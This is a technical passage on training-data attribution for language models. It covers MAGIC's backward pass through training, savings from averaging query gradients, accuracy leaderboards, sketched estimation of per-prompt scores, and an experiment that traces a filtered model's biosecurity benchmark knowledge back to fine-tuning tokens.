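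Averaging saves the most with MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025). This method gives every training example a weight, normally 1, and computes exactly how a small change in each weight would affect the measurement at the end of training. It doesn't use an inverse Hessian or assume that training reached a minimum.

The calculation starts with the query gradient at the final parameters and works backward through the training run. At each step, the program:

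1. Loads the model's state and the batch of training examples from that step.
2. Calculates how the weight of each example in the batch affects the measurement through this step's update.
3. Converts the gradient with respect to the state after the step into the gradient with respect to the state before it.

Suppose a one-parameter model trains on example 1 and then on example 2, with a learning rate of 0.1. The slopes of their losses are 3 and 1, and the second loss has a curvature of 2. Increasing the weight of example 2 by a small ε changes the final parameter by −0.1ε. Increasing the weight of example 1 by ε changes the parameter by −0.3ε at first, but training on example 2 multiplies this change by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, leaving −0.24ε.

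| Query | Query gradient | Score of example 1 | Score of example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 10 | −2.4 | −1 |
| Prompt B | 20 | −4.8 | −2 |
| Mean query gradient | 15 | −3.6 | −1.5 |

The factors −0.24 and −0.1 depend only on the training run, so the scores are linear in the query gradient and the identity is exact. The identity also holds for a gradient built from a judge's verdicts.

Working backward requires the model's state at every training step. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Adam, one state takes 84 GB at 32 bits per number, so storing the states for 1,000 steps would take 84 TB. MAGIC saves only a few states and recomputes the others as needed. For T training steps, the number of saved states grows with log T, and the total work is about T + T log T training steps. Quirke and colleagues added a version that saves about √T states and does work proportional to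 T.

Ilyas and Engstrom found that one query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. At that rate, querying 500 prompts separately would take as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs, while a single query for their mean would still take as much as three to five. They mention attributing several test examples at once as a problem for future work, but averaging already solves it for anyone who needs only the average.

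Averaging changes which methods are practical. According to Bergson's documentation, EK-FAC and TrackStar take as much compute as one to two training runs, and most of that compute doesn't grow with the number of queries. They therefore need far less compute than MAGIC for 500 separate prompts, but not for one mean query. For a single test image and a small classifier, Ilyas and Engstrom found MAGIC faster than EK-FAC.

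MAGIC has requirements that averaging doesn't relax. It needs access to the training run, so someone with only the final weights of an open model can use it for fine-tuning but not for pretraining. Training must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the example weights lead to predictable changes in the result. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps before the attributed part of the run, but this leaves out the influence of the data in those steps.

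### A mean query for a whole benchmark

Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC with a mean query to find which training tokens contributed to a model's knowledge of biosecurity. They used LoRA to fine-tune Deep Ignorance 7B, a model whose developers had filtered hazardous knowledge out of its pretraining data. Of the 130 million fine-tuning tokens, 85% came from a collection of biosecurity-related text. The query combined the questions from a subset of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. MAGIC then scored each training token.

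Retraining the model without the 10% of tokens that scored highest raised the evaluation loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random 10%. If the loss is the usual average of negative log-probabilities, an increase of 0.062 means the geometric mean probability of the correct answers fell by about 6%.

For every 100 questions in the benchmark, separate MAGIC queries would have taken as much computation as 300 to 500 fine-tuning runs. The result shows that one averaged query can find training data that matters for a whole benchmark. But the query and the evaluation seem to use the same questions, so it's less clear how well the scores would predict the loss on new questions. The experiment also doesn't include an attribution method that needs less computation, so it can't show how much MAGIC's extra accuracy contributed.

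### How accurate the methods are

For the GPT-2 test described earlier, Quirke and colleagues retrained the model 400 times and calculated the LDS for each of 50 test passages. In October 2026, they published a newer leaderboard with version 2.4.0 of Bergson. It uses four epochs of fine-tuning and adds a test that removes the 1% of training data ranked highest for a query, then measures how much more the loss on that query rises than after random removal.

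| Method | LDS in the original paper | LDS in October 2026 | Extra loss after removing the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.931 | 0.100 |
| EK-FAC with ASTRA | – | 0.685 | 0.077 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.473 | 0.071 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.454 | 0.070 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.276 | 0.045 |
| BM25 (word matching) | – | 0.220 | 0.062 |

The ranking of the methods depends on the test. BM25's LDS is less than half of EK-FAC's, but BM25 does nearly as well in the removal test, where their confidence intervals overlap. Word matching may be harder to beat when each query is a single passage of text than when the query represents a behavior with no characteristic wording.

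All these results are for single queries, so they don't show how accurately a mean query predicts an average. One could test this with the 400 retrained models, without any new training, by averaging the 50 losses for each model, averaging the 50 lists of scores, and calculating a single LDS from these averages.

Speed comparisons also usually assume separate queries. Liu and colleagues removed training sequences one at a time and measured the changes in loss on 64 test sequences. On GPT-2, MAGIC's scores had a correlation of 0.833 with these changes. AdamW-influence, which also follows the training run, reached 0.845 in less time. But Liu and colleagues measured speed in queries per second over all 64 queries, and MAGIC would need only one backward pass for a mean query.

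### Many queries on a limited budget

Sometimes the scores for individual prompts matter, but running a separate MAGIC pass for every prompt takes too much computation. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) estimates these scores from fewer passes. Let Y be the table of influence scores, with a row for each prompt and a column for each training example. A backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of query gradients returns the same weighted sum of the rows of Y. The mean query is the case where all the weights are equal.

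With a budget of B passes, Chen and colleagues' method measures B weighted sums and estimates each row of Y as the closest combination of those sums. Finding that combination requires the dot product of each unknown row with each measured sum. A forward pass through training, which tracks how a change in the example weights changes the final parameters, gives these dot products for all the prompts at once. They credit this step to Gunn's *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026).

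The first worked example in the section on influence scores had the rows (2, 1, 2) for prompt A and (0, 2, −2) for prompt B. Their mean is (1, 1.5, 0). If this is the only measured sum, the estimated rows are about (1.08, 1.62, 0) and (0.92, 1.38, 0). These have the correct mean, but both give the third training example a score of 0, although its actual scores are 2 for prompt A and −2 for prompt B.

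Chen and colleagues propose two ways to choose the weighted sums. MAGE minimizes the total error in Y, so it concentrates on prompts with large scores. SPELL gives each prompt equal importance, which improves the average LDS. The table shows SPELL's results for 500 queries, using an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a language model with 92 million parameters fine-tuned on short stories. In each LDS test, they removed a random 1% of the training data.

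| Backward passes | LDS on CIFAR-10 | LDS on the stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.335 | 0.393 |
| 100 | 0.454 | 0.545 |
| 500 (exact MAGIC scores) | 0.909 | 0.995 |

With 50 passes, computing exact scores for 50 of the queries and estimating the rest from them gave 0.223 and 0.268, so choosing the combinations carefully helps. Still, a fifth of the full budget recovers only about half of the full LDS, whereas the average over all 500 queries takes one pass and has no estimation error. A sensible variation would measure the mean first and use the remaining passes to separate the prompts. The estimated rows would then always average to the exact mean, as they do in the example.

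Gunn's own method does most of its computation before anyone chooses a query. It runs training while tracking the effects of random changes to the example weights, including higher-order effects, and stores the results. It can later predict how removing a small set of examples would change any measurement, without assuming that the examples' effects are additive. Averaging would save little because the method must evaluate every prompt either way.

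The number of stored results, each about as large as the model, grows with 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, predicting a behavior rate to within one percentage point would take about 10,000 results, or 140 TB for the 7-billion-parameter model. The guarantee also depends on the measurement being stable under small changes in the data, which Gunn has tested only on a very small language model.

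### Getting some of the detail back

A mean query returns N scores, which are not enough to recover the NQ separate scores. Without those, it is impossible to reweight the prompts afterward, remove a faulty one, or calculate how much the scores vary between prompts.

Dividing the prompts into ten groups keeps some of this information. Ten mean gradients for the 7-billion-parameter model take 140 GB instead of 14 TB, and the program can score them all in the same pass over the training data. The researcher can then give the groups any weights. If the groups are random and equal in size, the standard deviation of a training example's ten scores, divided by √10, estimates the standard error of their mean.

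Another option is to calculate a separate score for each prompt, but only for the training examples that rank highest. EK-FAC's approximation of H⁻¹ is symmetric, so one can apply it to the training gradients instead of the query gradients, then take dot products with each query gradient as it is computed. For the top 100 examples and 1,000 prompts, processing four examples at a time takes 25 passes over the prompts, or 25,000 query gradients. Together with the 100 IHVPs, this takes about 3% as much computation as the original pass over a million training sequences. It shows whether a top-ranked example affects most of the prompts or only a few, but it can't find examples that rank low because their effects on different prompts cancel.

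With MAGIC, one forward pass through training computes how the final parameters change with the weight of a single training example. The dot product of that change with each of the 1,000 query gradients is the example's exact score for that prompt. Checking the five highest-ranked examples would therefore take five forward passes instead of 1,000 backward passes, one for each prompt.
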